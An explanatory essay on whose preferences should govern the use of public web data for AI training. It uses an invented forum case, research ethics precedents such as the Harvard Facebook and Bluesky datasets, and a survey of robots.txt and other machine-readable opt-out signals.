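# Whose Preferences Should Govern the Use of Public Web Data to Train AI

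## Who has a stake in a public web page, and what counts as evidence of a preference

Developers train language models largely on public web data, which is text, images and other material that anyone can reach online without special permission. Training means running a model over a large amount of this material and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the material well. Some of the material comes from encyclopedias and government reports. Much of the rest comes from forum posts, comments and reviews, which were mostly written for other readers and often describe people who wrote none of it. Developers seldom ask the writers or the people described about this use.

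Publishers, artists, platforms, regulators and AI companies now argue over training AI on public web data, and most of them appeal at some point to what people want. As evidence, they tend to cite websites' machine-readable opt-out signals, the terms users accept when they join a platform, or surveys. How much any of these shows about what people want depends on who has a stake in a web page and what counts as evidence of a preference.

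### From page to training data

The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it fetches. Many developers run their own crawlers and also draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web and lets anyone download the result. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that its crawler fetched 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, or roughly 1,800 pages a second. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists both routes and dates the company's own crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026. The model's training text from all sources exceeds 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) described its crawlers as reaching "most forms of publicly available online data".

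Filtering comes next, and most developers publish little about it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes it in unusual detail. The team began with about 252 billion documents from Common Crawl. They removed spam, pages full of internal repetition and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion, and then removed copies, which left 9.7 billion. A small classifier scored each remaining page for quality, and the best pages could appear up to seven times in the final mix.

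None of those steps depends on whether the writer would object. The Olmo team came closest to considering this when they filtered a separate collection of academic PDFs by whether people intend each type of document for public dissemination. The rule keeps a conference paper that gives its author's employer but excludes a bank statement with the same name and employer. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs. The rule is sensible for PDFs but would work poorly for forum threads, which people publish on purpose but which may describe someone else's hospital stay.

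Nobody writes to authors for permission when crawling 1,800 pages a second, but scale is only part of the reason. Crawlers work by web address, which leads to a server and not to the person behind a nickname, let alone the people that person wrote about. The law also doesn't always give developers a reason to ask. The European Union permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rightsholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form, as Lawenda explains in *Who sets the consent signal* (2026), so the burden falls on whoever objects.

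A person can't object to a model's training on her page unless she knows about it, and she has little chance of finding out. EU rules require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template calls for a list of the top 10% of the domains that a developer scraped. The list names sites rather than pages, and a small site may well be left out. Under the heading for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site instead, including "community and general-interest sites". The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 such summaries but could not find any for 46 other models. It graded GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Pleias earned an A+ on both for the summary of its Baguettotron and Monad models, so the format allows better summaries.

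### Ana's post and who has a stake in it

In an invented case, Ana belongs to a forum for people who build model boats. She posts that she will miss the spring meeting because her brother is ill, and describes his diagnosis, the hospital and how badly he is taking the treatment. She writes under a nickname, but the regulars know who she is. A retired teacher runs the forum on a hosted platform, whose owner supplies the software and servers for thousands of similar forums. Some months later, a news site quotes three sentences of Ana's post in an article on families who care for sick relatives. Crawlers visit both the forum page and the article.

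Her words now appear on two sites run by different operators, so if one site blocks a developer, the developer can still collect them from the other. Removing duplicates would not help her either. The Olmo team's procedure strips repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly eighty words, but keeps at least one occurrence of each.

Ana is the poster. She wrote for fellow hobbyists, and she may care who else reads her post, whether someone recognizes her, or whether she gets credit. She may equally be glad if a model learns something from her post about looking after a sick person. She usually also holds the copyright in the post, which makes her a rightsholder, and because it describes her own life, she is one of its data subjects.

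Her brother is only a data subject. He has the most to lose, but he has the least say because he didn't write the post, has no account on the forum and may not know that the post exists.

The retired teacher is the site operator and wants newcomers to find the forum through search engines without the hosting bill going up. Crawlers can raise that bill, and even Wikipedia has struggled with the extra traffic, as Hingle and Knodel note in *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (2025), an article on the text file in which site operators tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. Ana may welcome an operator's decision to block AI crawlers, even if the operator made it only to save money.

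The platform sells a service to operators, and one decision it makes can change the settings of thousands of forums. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that an intermediary sets on behalf of its users. The platform may expect such a setting to please its customers. It may also hope to license the forums' contents itself, in which case its interest in keeping crawlers out is close to the opposite of Ana's.

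The news publisher holds the copyright in the article, except for the sentences it took from Ana. Publishers worry most about substitution, where readers get a summary from an AI system and never visit the site. Keller's *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (2026), a policy brief on opt-out standards, gives this worry as one reason a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, could not agree on a vocabulary. Publishers wanted to signal their wishes about how finished models use content, as well as about training, and AI developers opposed them. Developers want broad data and legal safety, and they would rather not negotiate with millions of people.

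The public has interests on both sides. People use the models, and they also benefit from the archives in other ways. Researchers, for example, have used Common Crawl to monitor online censorship and detect phishing. Hingle and Knodel report that Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, warned that removing publishers' material from such archives threatens the open web. But some people might hesitate to describe an illness on a forum if they thought a machine would be reading. Choosing between all these parties is a separate problem, and it requires first finding out what each of them wants.

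### Wanting, expecting, agreeing and being allowed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers one thing to another. Ana might prefer that AI models not train on her forum posts, but still prefer training to putting the forum behind a login page. A survey question that doesn't name the alternative therefore captures only part of her preference. Preferences can also have gaps, where a person has not settled how two options compare. Thinking the matter over would lead to only one possible preference in some cases, but in others the result could depend on what prompted the thinking. Many posters have probably never compared a world in which a model trains on their posts with one in which it doesn't. If their answer would depend on what prompted them to think about it, they have no settled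 preference for a survey to discover, and the survey may help to create one.

An expectation is a belief about what will happen. It can be accurate and unwelcome.

Consent changes what other people may do. Renzo writes in *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) that when you agree to lend someone your car, you waive a right, and the borrower no longer wrongs you by taking the car. You can consent without wanting the outcome. Renzo's example is a person who offers the car for the sake of the friendship and doesn't care whether the friend drives it. He adds that you can release others only from duties they owe you, so Ana can waive her own claims over the forum post but not her brother's.

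Philosophers disagree about whether a person must communicate consent for it to count. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is a state of mind and that outward signs are only evidence of it. Others think consent requires at least an attempt to convey it. Both camps, as Renzo describes them, require the state of mind, so the dispute makes little difference here. If a hosting company writes a line into a file without Ana's knowledge, the line is not her consent on either view, unless she has authorized the company to decide for her.

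The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of rights helps distinguish legal permission from a right to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights lists his four elements as the privilege, the claim, the power and the immunity. A developer with legal permission has a privilege, because it has no duty to leave the page alone. The right to refuse in the EU's rule on data mining is a power, because a rightsholder who reserves the use replaces the developer's privilege with a duty to leave the page alone. Keller points out that there is no worldwide default, so the same words on a website may have legal effect in one jurisdiction and none in another. He adds that the newer phrase "AI preferences" extends from rightsholders to "contentholders", which fits the retired teacher, who holds many posts but owns the copyright in few of them.

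For any two of these ideas, one can apply without the other. The cases below concern only copyright law. Ana's brother may have his own grounds to object under data protection law, which is separate.

| Pair | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Preference and expectation | Ana assumes that AI companies copy everything on the forum, and wishes they didn't. |
| Preference and consent | Ana would be pleased if a medical chatbot learned from her post, but she has never waived any claim over it. |
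| Preference and legal permission | Her brother wants no model to train on the post. EU copyright law lets a developer use the page anyway. |
| Preference and right to refuse | The news publisher may reserve its article, but would rather have it in the training data. |
| Expectation and consent | The retired teacher has watched AI crawlers in the server logs for a year and has never agreed to their visits. |
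| Expectation and legal permission | Ana believes that a developer needs her signature. In the EU it can mine the post without one. |
| Expectation and right to refuse | As copyright holder Ana may reserve her post. She has never heard of this and expects to have no say. |
| Consent and legal permission | Ana tells a developer to use the whole news article. The publisher has reserved its rights, so the developer still lacks permission. |
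| Consent and right to refuse | The publisher could refuse and hasn't, because the employee who handled such things left. Nobody there has agreed to anything. |
| Legal permission and right to refuse | In a country that allows all training on public pages, the developer has permission and Ana has no power to end it. |

### When a signal is evidence

We can only infer other people's preferences from signals, such as a line in a file, a ticked box, or an answer to a questionnaire. A signal is evidence of a preference to the extent that it would have been different if the preference had been different. One way to measure this is to compare how likely the signal is among people who have the preference with how likely it is among people who don't.

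The same opt-out line can be strong or weak evidence that a forum's operator objects to AI training, depending on whether the software adds it by default. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all forum operators object. On one platform, the software adds an opt-out unless the operator removes it, and hardly anyone opens the settings, so 95% of objectors have the opt-out and so do 90% of everyone else. Finding an opt-out there should raise your estimate that the operator objects from 50% to about 51%. On another platform, operators must switch the opt-out on, which 20% of objectors do and 1% of the others. An opt-out there should raise the estimate to about 95%, while its absence should lower it only to about 45%, because four in five objectors never switched it on.

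*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after hire. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% had. The new default most likely raised enrollment without changing how many employees wanted a pension.

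In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, with no reference to states of mind. On that definition, an employee who stays in the plan prefers to be in it, so this problem could not arise. Most economists have not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Beshears and colleagues distinguish the preferences that behavior reveals from those that represent a person's actual interests. They expect the two to differ when choices are passive or complex, when people have little experience of the results, when a third party is marketing something, and when the consequences are far off. Most of these conditions apply to posting on a forum. Beshears and colleagues still treat behavior as evidence, but they recommend combining several imperfect methods, including asking people directly and looking at cases where people had to make an active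 choice.

Five questions help find where a signal fails to reflect a preference, and they apply equally to a file on a server, a contract and a survey.

The forum's opt-out file would have been the same whatever Ana thought about training, but it might have been different if the platform's managers had thought differently. The file is therefore good evidence of the managers' preferences and almost no evidence of Ana's. Lawenda notes that the EU's rule treats an opt-out as the rightsholder's own decision, even though site owners often don't hold the rights in what they publish.

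Evidence of a preference should identify the use it concerns. Consent covers some actions and not others, and the encyclopedia entry *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) lists what determines which actions it covers among the main open questions on the subject. A forum member who agrees to let a search engine index a thread has taken no position on training. Someone who tells a pollster they dislike "AI using my data" could be thinking of training, targeted advertising or face recognition.

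Valid consent depends on what a person knows about the act, and Alexander calls the question of how much they must know difficult and undertheorized. A similar question arises about how well informed people must be for their stated preferences to count as evidence. Hingle and Knodel recount that when the social network Bluesky proposed letting its users say whether outsiders could use their posts for purposes such as generative AI, some users thought Bluesky had changed its own stance on training. Their anger was real, but they were objecting to something the company had not proposed. Ordinary experience won't correct such mistakes, because nothing happens on Ana's screen when a model trains on her post.

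Agreement is better evidence of a preference when the speaker was free to refuse. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, an earlier entry in the same encyclopedia, rules out agreement obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. Even without these, refusing can do the speaker too much harm to be a realistic option. In January 2026 Keller described a dominant search provider that let publishers refuse AI-generated summaries only by leaving its search index. Staying in the index showed that a publisher wanted search traffic, but it revealed very little about what the publisher thought of the summaries.

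The people who express a preference may not represent everyone with a stake. Ten thousand opt-outs from newspapers are weak evidence of what people on hobby forums want, and a survey of people who enjoy answering surveys may miss those who guard their privacy most closely. Some people are left out of every sample. Ana's brother has no website, so a count of websites can't include him, and he never joined the forum, so neither the platform's terms nor a poll of members would reach him.

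## What research ethics says about using public posts without asking

University researchers studied people's posts without asking well before anyone trained a chatbot on them, so research ethics already has rules for the practice and some carefully argued cases. The US rules are permissive, mostly for reasons that have little to do with what posters want.

### Why US rules usually let public posts through

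The main US rule is the Common Rule, a federal policy on research with human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services and 15 other departments and agencies issued the current version in January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Where the policy applies in full, researchers need approval from an institutional review board and, normally, each subject's informed consent. A board has at least five members, including at least one with no other tie to the institution.

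The Common Rule, the US federal policy on human-subjects research, doesn't cover most work on public posts. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) limits the policy to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that trains a model with its own money. A federally funded study involves a human subject only if the researchers interact with a living person or handle identifiable private information about one. Private information includes information about behavior in a setting where a person "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place". It also includes information that a person provides for a specific purpose and "can reasonably expect will not be made public", such as a medical record. A post on an open forum fits neither description well, since the forum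 records what people write and shows it to others.

Even identifiable private information is exempt from the consent requirement when it is publicly available and researchers reuse it for a new study. This exemption matters most for someone like Ana's brother. He told his doctors and family about his illness and could reasonably expect that none of them would publish it, so his diagnosis looks like private information under the rule. But his sister has since posted it on a forum, and the exemption applies no matter who made the information public. The rule therefore protects him from a researcher who wants his hospital file but not from one who scrapes the forum.

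Universities turn all this into short instructions. UMBC's *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* tells researchers that they don't need to apply to the board to work on public datasets. The University of Arizona's *Internet and Social Media Research* (2022) counts data as private if researchers need special permission, a password or registration to access it. So whether anyone reviews a study of Ana's posts may depend on whether the retired teacher put the forum behind a login, perhaps to keep out spam.

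In March 2013, the committee that advised HHS on these rules, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), issued advice on internet research that HHS still hosts. It said that researchers should treat what people intentionally post as public unless the law, the site's privacy policy or its terms indicate otherwise. But it added that researchers should take into account any norms or requests that people in an online space have expressed, even if these aren't binding. A pinned notice on Ana's forum asking researchers to stay away would be one such request.

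The committee had become less comfortable by 2022, when SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* concluded that much AI research complies with the Common Rule without necessarily protecting people. It noted that the exemptions predate the mass collection of data, and that people might not have posted at all if they had known about later uses. It also doubted that the line between private and public still marked an ethically important distinction. This was only advice, and according to HHS the committee ceased to exist on March 31, 2025. HHS has since listed revising the rule among its deregulatory priorities, with wider exemptions as one example.

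Some studies do need review, for instance when the posts sit behind a password. A board can still waive consent if it finds that all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk, which means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the work with the identities removed.
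- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Where appropriate, the subjects receive further relevant information afterward.

SACHRP thought that AI research would very likely get a waiver if it ever reached a review board. It expected the research to count as minimal risk because collecting and using data has become part of everyday life. This reasoning is strange because it implies that the more data companies collect, the less risk each new collection adds.

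None of the five conditions concerns what the subjects would want. But a separate provision bars the board from waiving consent for anyone who refused when researchers asked for broad consent to store and later use their information. The provision covers only people who were asked, so it would not apply to Ana if she had complained about scraping in another thread.

### The Harvard Facebook dataset

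*But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) criticized a study whose researchers had gone through all the official steps. To study how friendships and tastes change over college, a team from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, downloaded the Facebook profiles of an entire freshman class in March 2006, with permission from Facebook and the college, and went back each year until 2009. The team's assistants could view the profiles of 1,446 of the 1,640 students. The data covered gender, ethnicity, home state, major, political views, sexual interests, friendships and cultural tastes, and the team added housing records from the college. Nobody asked the students, but Harvard's review board approved the project. The lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, later explained that Harvard was on board because the team never talked to the students.

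The project's federal funder required data sharing, so the team released the first year's data in September 2008. The team replaced names with numbers, held back the labels for cultural tastes until 2011, and described the source only as a private university in the Northeast. Anyone who wanted the data had to promise not to identify people in it.

Zimmer identified the college within days without opening the dataset. The codebook, which anyone could download, described a private, coeducational institution with 1,640 students in the class of 2009, and another description of the project placed it in New England. A search of a college directory left seven candidates. The codebook also listed the students' majors, including Near Eastern Languages and Civilizations, and only Harvard offered all of them. Kaufman had said in a recorded talk that freshmen choose up to seven friends to live with,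 which matched Harvard's housing lottery.

Zimmer did not try to identify any student. But the class included only one person each from Delaware, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana and Wyoming, so an old local news story about a Harvard admission might be enough to identify one of them and link that student to the politics and sexual interests recorded in the data. The team suspended access in October 2008, and the data was still offline in May 2010.

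Kaufman defended the project by saying "we have not accessed any information not otherwise available on Facebook". He compared it to sitting in a public square and taking notes on passersby, which few people think requires consent. His defense depends on a factual premise, that the data was already open to everyone, and a moral one, that researchers may freely collect and republish anything that is.

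The factual premise fails because Facebook let users show their profiles only to people in their own network, such as Harvard's, and the assistants who downloaded the profiles were in that network. A student could have hidden her profile from everyone outside Harvard and still ended up in a public dataset. The team was partly aware of this, since it warned in its codebook that a profile was "public" or "private" only from the viewpoint of the assistant who downloaded it. Zimmer does not know how many students had restricted their profiles, but he thinks some probably had.

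Zimmer disputes the moral premise, arguing that the public square is a bad comparison. An observer in a square sees whoever happens to be there, can't watch everyone at once, and learns little about them beyond rough age and gender. The Harvard team, by contrast, worked from a list of names and followed a whole class for four years. Zimmer adds that a person can be wronged without tangible harm, because moving her information out of the setting she meant it for and into a database is an affront to her dignity. Someone who thinks privacy matters only when harm follows will find this last point unpersuasive, and Zimmer does little to argue against that view.

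The factual premise is true for Ana's forum because anyone can read her post. Any objection to collecting it therefore has to dispute the moral premise. Zimmer does so by arguing that privacy depends on context, relying on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

### Does the flow fit the setting?

Nissenbaum developed her theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 article and a 2009 book. She starts by observing that people share information all the time, and object when it is passed on inappropriately. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her case with a specialist, but would be appalled if the doctor shared the same facts with her employer.

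To analyze a flow of information, one first identifies the setting, then who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is, and on what terms it passes (in confidence, for example, or under legal compulsion). One then compares the flow with the settled norms of that setting. If any element has changed in a way that breaks those norms, there is a presumption against the new flow. The presumption can be overcome if the new flow serves people's interests, wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did.

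Here is Ana's post before and after a developer collects it:

| Element | On the forum | In the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A hobby forum whose regulars know one another | A collection of billions of pages for building a product |
| Sender | Ana | Whoever runs the crawler |
| Recipient | Members and the occasional visitor | A developer, and possibly people who use the model |
| Subject | Ana and her brother | Ana and her brother |
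| Type of information | Illness, treatment, a family's worries | Illness, treatment, a family's worries |
| Terms | An explanation to friends, who can reply; Ana can usually edit or delete it | No notice to Ana, and no easy way for her to take it back |

Putting Ana's post in a training set keeps the people and the facts the same but changes nearly everything else. Members of a forum like this one would probably think it fine to send her sympathy but wrong to pass her brother's diagnosis to strangers, so there is a presumption against using the post for training. It is hard to see what would overcome that presumption, since leaving out this one post would make almost no difference to a model, and the person who bears the risk gets no benefit that others don't.

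The result is different for Ana's posts about varnishing a hull. She wrote them for any model builder who might need them, and a chatbot that passes on the advice arguably does what the forum is for, though the forum may lose visitors as a result. So a developer who took contextual integrity seriously would sort posts by content rather than include or exclude the whole site. The Olmo team's PDF filter, which kept types of documents that people intend for the public, was a crude version of this.

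Contextual integrity depends on settled norms, which the open web often lacks. Search engines were copying forums long before AI developers were, so a developer can say that copying by machines is already a normal part of posting in public. Surveys of how posters regard researchers' use of their posts give some evidence of what the norms are, but not of what they should be. Contextual integrity is also a poor guide to what an individual poster wants. It judges by the community's norms, so its verdict is the same whether Ana is much more private than her fellow members or much less.

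The Association of Internet Researchers, an academic society, gives its members similar advice. Its 2002 guidelines, as Zimmer notes, emphasize informed consent and the ethical expectations of the venue under study. The 2012 and 2019 editions offer questions to work through at each stage of a project rather than fixed rules, and say that researchers owe more protection to more vulnerable people. The 2019 edition, which Zimmer helped write, accepts that consent is often impracticable for very large datasets. One option it raises is to wait until publication and ask only the people the researcher wants to quote.

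Asking Ana before printing her sentences, but not before counting words across a million threads, is a sensible compromise for a study. It fits AI training less well, because a developer begins by processing text in bulk and can end up with a model that sometimes reproduces passages from it. When that happens, no one decides to quote Ana, so there is no point at which someone could ask her first.

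### A million Bluesky posts

Bluesky is a harder case than Facebook because every post is public and goes into an open feed that any program can read. On November 26, 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a million posts from that feed to the company's platform for sharing models and datasets. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reports that he removed them the following day.

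Van Strien had been fairly open about the dataset. Its description, quoted in *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, listed uses such as training language models and research on content moderation, and ruled out impersonating users or extracting their personal information. But the posts came with their users' identifiers, and Candid.Technology's *One million Bluesky public posts released on Hugging Face* mentions a search tool for locating users by them. Hundreds of people complained. Van Strien deleted the data and apologized, writing that his approach had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection", as 404 Media reported.

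404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* found that soon after the protest, other people uploaded datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, some apparently to annoy the people who had complained. At least six more datasets were on Hugging Face at the time.

It is not obvious what van Strien did wrong. He took only what anyone could take, and he gave his reasons. A company that copies the same feed into a private training set does most of what he did but tells no one, and it gets no angry replies. The protest was therefore partly a response to his openness, and judging wrongdoing by such protests would reward developers for keeping quiet.

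The protest is good evidence of what the people who took part preferred, but poor evidence of everyone else's preferences. Those who replied had seen a post that was going viral because people were angry about it. *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, written from the AI side, describes strong anti-AI sentiment on the network, so some people may have been objecting to AI in general and would have minded a dataset for linguists much less.

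404 Media reports that earlier that year, researchers had used 235 million Bluesky posts to study how disinformation spreads. They anonymized the data and explained how people could have their posts excluded. Their dataset was more than 200 times larger than van Strien's, and the opt-out suggests that they didn't get consent in advance either. By the standards of internet research, van Strien's main mistakes were publishing the identifiers and offering no clear way to opt out. He apologized for not getting consent, but researchers working at this scale rarely get it.

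### From a study to a commercial model

Some of these norms carry over easily to a company training a model for sale, but a few make little sense outside a study.

Boards can waive consent only when getting it is impracticable and the risk is minimal. A crawl of billions of pages meets the first condition, but the second gets harder to establish as the collection grows. A board that reviews a study of 1,640 students can consider the risk to the one student from Wyoming. Billions of pages will include some about people hiding from violent former partners, and nobody can check every page to find them.

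Training AI also differs from research in its purpose, though less than it seems. SACHRP considered the argument that collecting data to train an algorithm isn't research, because it isn't meant to produce general knowledge. It rejected this for tools intended for use on a wider population, and said that such work should get the same oversight as the development of a diagnostic test. On that view, training a commercial model is the kind of activity that research norms exist for. But SACHRP also described the exemptions as a balance between the common good of new knowledge and the autonomy of individuals, and a company that keeps its findings to itself contributes less of that knowledge. Its product may still help many people, and that should count, but it is a different justification and needs its own argument.

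A study also usually has a specific question, whereas people can use a general model for almost anything. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues interviewed 19 qualitative researchers who had tried using a language model in place of human interview subjects. The researchers objected, among other things, that this takes away participants' chance to consent. A model trained on forum posts could stand in for the people who wrote them in a study they would have refused to join. Developers can't describe such uses to posters beforehand because they don't know what the uses will be.

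Training a model may leave people harder to trace than publishing a research dataset does. Anyone can look up a Bluesky user in a published dataset, while a finished model contains no list of users and posts. Still, the training data exists somewhere, and models can repeat parts of it. Stripping out account names, the standard precaution in research, would do little for Ana's brother, because the text would still identify him through his diagnosis, the hospital and the sister who is missing the spring meeting.

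The right to withdraw is hard to apply to AI training. Under the Common Rule, researchers who seek consent must tell subjects that they can stop taking part at any time without penalty. Bluesky's guidelines similarly require services built on the network to have a way of deleting content when a user asks. A developer can delete a post from its files and leave it out of the next model, but it has no cheap and reliable way to remove the post's influence from a model it has already trained. Developers should tell people this before collecting their data, because only an objection made before collection can be fully effective.

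Commercial training also lacks an independent review board. *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, from PRIM&R, an association for research ethics professionals, says one reason so much AI research escapes oversight is that companies often collect, own and use the data. But the difference from academic research is easy to overstate, because most academic work on public posts is also exempt, and the board that reviewed the Harvard project approved it. A company that set up a similar board would gain an outside member and someone whose job was to ask awkward questions, but not a rule that gives Ana's brother a say.

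### "Then don't post"

The person who uploaded the 298 million Bluesky posts gave a blunt defense: "If you don't want to be recorded, then don't post it."

A better version of the argument for using public posts without asking is that people who publish something let strangers read it, remember it and learn from it, and we don't usually think that readers need permission to learn. Historians, critics and journalists depend on this freedom. The Common Rule leaves journalism, biography and historical scholarship about particular people outside its definition of research. If researchers always needed consent, a politician could veto any study of her own public statements. In its 2013 advice to HHS, SACHRP also said that a poster's expectation of privacy isn't always reasonable, since a website that archives posts is recording them.

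This seems right about a lot of public web data. It is a good privacy argument for letting anyone train on government reports, published essays and instructions for varnishing a hull, though copyright is a separate question. It also explains why Zimmer's objection to the public square can't settle the issue for AI. He worried that systematic collection lets people learn things about an individual that no casual observer could. That is a serious objection to publishing a dataset of profiles, but a weaker one to training, where the developer mostly wants general patterns and has no particular interest in Ana.

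But under this defense, letting people read something means permitting every other use of it, and we don't reason that way elsewhere. Neil Brown, an internet lawyer, told 404 Media that some people regard personal data as "fair game" once someone has made it public, but that in his opinion the EU's data protection law doesn't work like that. (He also warned that the law doesn't cover everyone who handles Europeans' data.) Whether people who knowingly post where scraping happens have tacitly consented to it depends on how easily they could have objected, and "don't post" assumes that people lose nothing by staying silent. SACHRP observed in 2022 that people must now share information that used to be private to take part in ordinary life. Ana could have kept quiet about why she was missing the meeting, but she would have lost the sympathy of people who know her, which is much of the reason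 for belonging to a forum.

And the advice is useless to her brother, who followed it. He never posted anything.

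## How opt-out signals work and who can send them

An opt-out signal is a machine-readable statement that material should not be used for training. Crawlers can read it before copying a page, which is when an objection is most useful, because developers can't easily undo training. Site operators can now choose between several formats.

### Rules that name a crawler

The oldest format is robots.txt. Operators have used it since 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a formal standard for it in September 2022. Suppose the retired teacher who runs Ana's forum doesn't want OpenAI to train on it but would like people to find it through ChatGPT's search. The file could contain these lines:

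```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot collects them for search, and the slash stands for the whole site. Robots.txt has no field for what a developer may do with a page after fetching it. 日高 (2026) explains in *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* that these lines refuse training only because OpenAI has assigned a purpose to each crawler's name. Google also uses a name, Google-Extended, that belongs to no crawler. Google's ordinary crawler fetches the page either way, and Google then checks robots.txt for that name to decide whether it may train its Gemini models on the page.

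Operators who opt out by naming crawlers have to know every crawler, including new ones as they launch. OpenAI uses Common Crawl's archive as well as its own crawling, so the forum may still reach OpenAI unless the teacher also disallows Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Any crawler can also ignore the file, which is a request and doesn't block access.

### Signals about use

Cloudflare, whose network passes traffic between many websites and their visitors, introduced its Content Signals on September 24, 2025. These also go into robots.txt, but they concern what happens to a page after a crawler has fetched it:

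```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The asterisk means the rules apply to every crawler. A third signal, `ai-input`, covers feeding a page to a model while it answers a question. The operator left it out here, which under Cloudflare's policy neither grants nor refuses permission. Cloudflare also writes lines like these for customers who let it manage their robots.txt.

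A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, wrote the TDM Reservation Protocol with the EU's copyright rules in mind (TDM stands for text and data mining). The operator puts a small file at a fixed address on the site:

```
[
  {
    "location": "/",
    "tdm-reservation": 1
  }
]
```

A value of 1 reserves the rights in everything under that location, and a value of 0 leaves them unreserved. The operator can add a link to licensing terms, or send the same information in the HTTP header sent with each page.

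The IETF's own format is still a draft. Its AI Preferences working group has one document that defines the terms and another that sets out where to put them. In the second, Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a new line for robots.txt, which the same words in a page's header can replace. On the boat forum it might look like this:

```
User-Agent: *
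Allow: /
Disallow: /members/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /hull-guides/ train-ai=y
```

Crawlers may fetch everything except the members' area. The operator allows training on the hull guides but not on the other pages they fetch. This comes close to the sorting by content that contextual integrity recommends, as long as members keep family news out of the hull guides. The file contains no preference about the members' area because Illyes and Thomson attach preferences only to pages that crawlers may fetch.

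A developer who reads the file gets one of three values for each use: allowed, disallowed or unknown. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) assigns "unknown" whenever the operator has stated no preference, and takes no position on what a developer should then do. Typing errors also produce an "unknown". The only valid answers are `y` and `n`, so an operator who is used to Cloudflare's format and writes `train-ai=no` has expressed no preference, although anyone reading the file would understand it. Writing the label in capitals has the same effect.

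The category "train-ai" is also narrower than some operators may assume. In the September 14, 2026 version, which 日高 quotes, it covers changing the learned parameters of a generative model but excludes models that do only other jobs, such as ranking pages. Permission for search includes training models that serve only the search engine, so a site with `train-ai=n, search=y` has agreed to some training.

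Keller and Thomson warn that their text doesn't reflect the working group's consensus. They add that recipients of a preference can choose whether to follow it, and that the specification doesn't define how.

### The shared token of October 2026

On October 30, 2026, an Anthropic engineer, Kevin Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a simpler method to the IETF. An operator writes ordinary robots.txt rules but puts the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler would go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

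```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The operator objects to training on any part of the site except the press kit. Kelley treats the last line as a preference in favor of training on the press kit, not just as the absence of an objection.

The token works for every developer the way Google-Extended works for Google. It adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. This matters because, according to Sasson (2026) in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Google's software drops lines it doesn't recognize. Rules that address all crawlers with an asterisk never match the token, so no existing file expressed a preference under it when Kelley published it. A training crawler that respects the token still fetches the page, so the token wouldn't reduce the teacher's hosting bill.

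Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the same day. By early November none of them was reading the token yet.

| Company | When support starts | What refusing training through the token covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of Gemini models, and use of the site's pages in Gemini's answers, unless the site has its own rule for Google-Extended |
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | Training only; operators set use in AI answers separately |
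| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of its generative foundation models; existing rules for its crawlers stay in force |
| Anthropic | No date | Anthropic has started building support but has not described the scope |

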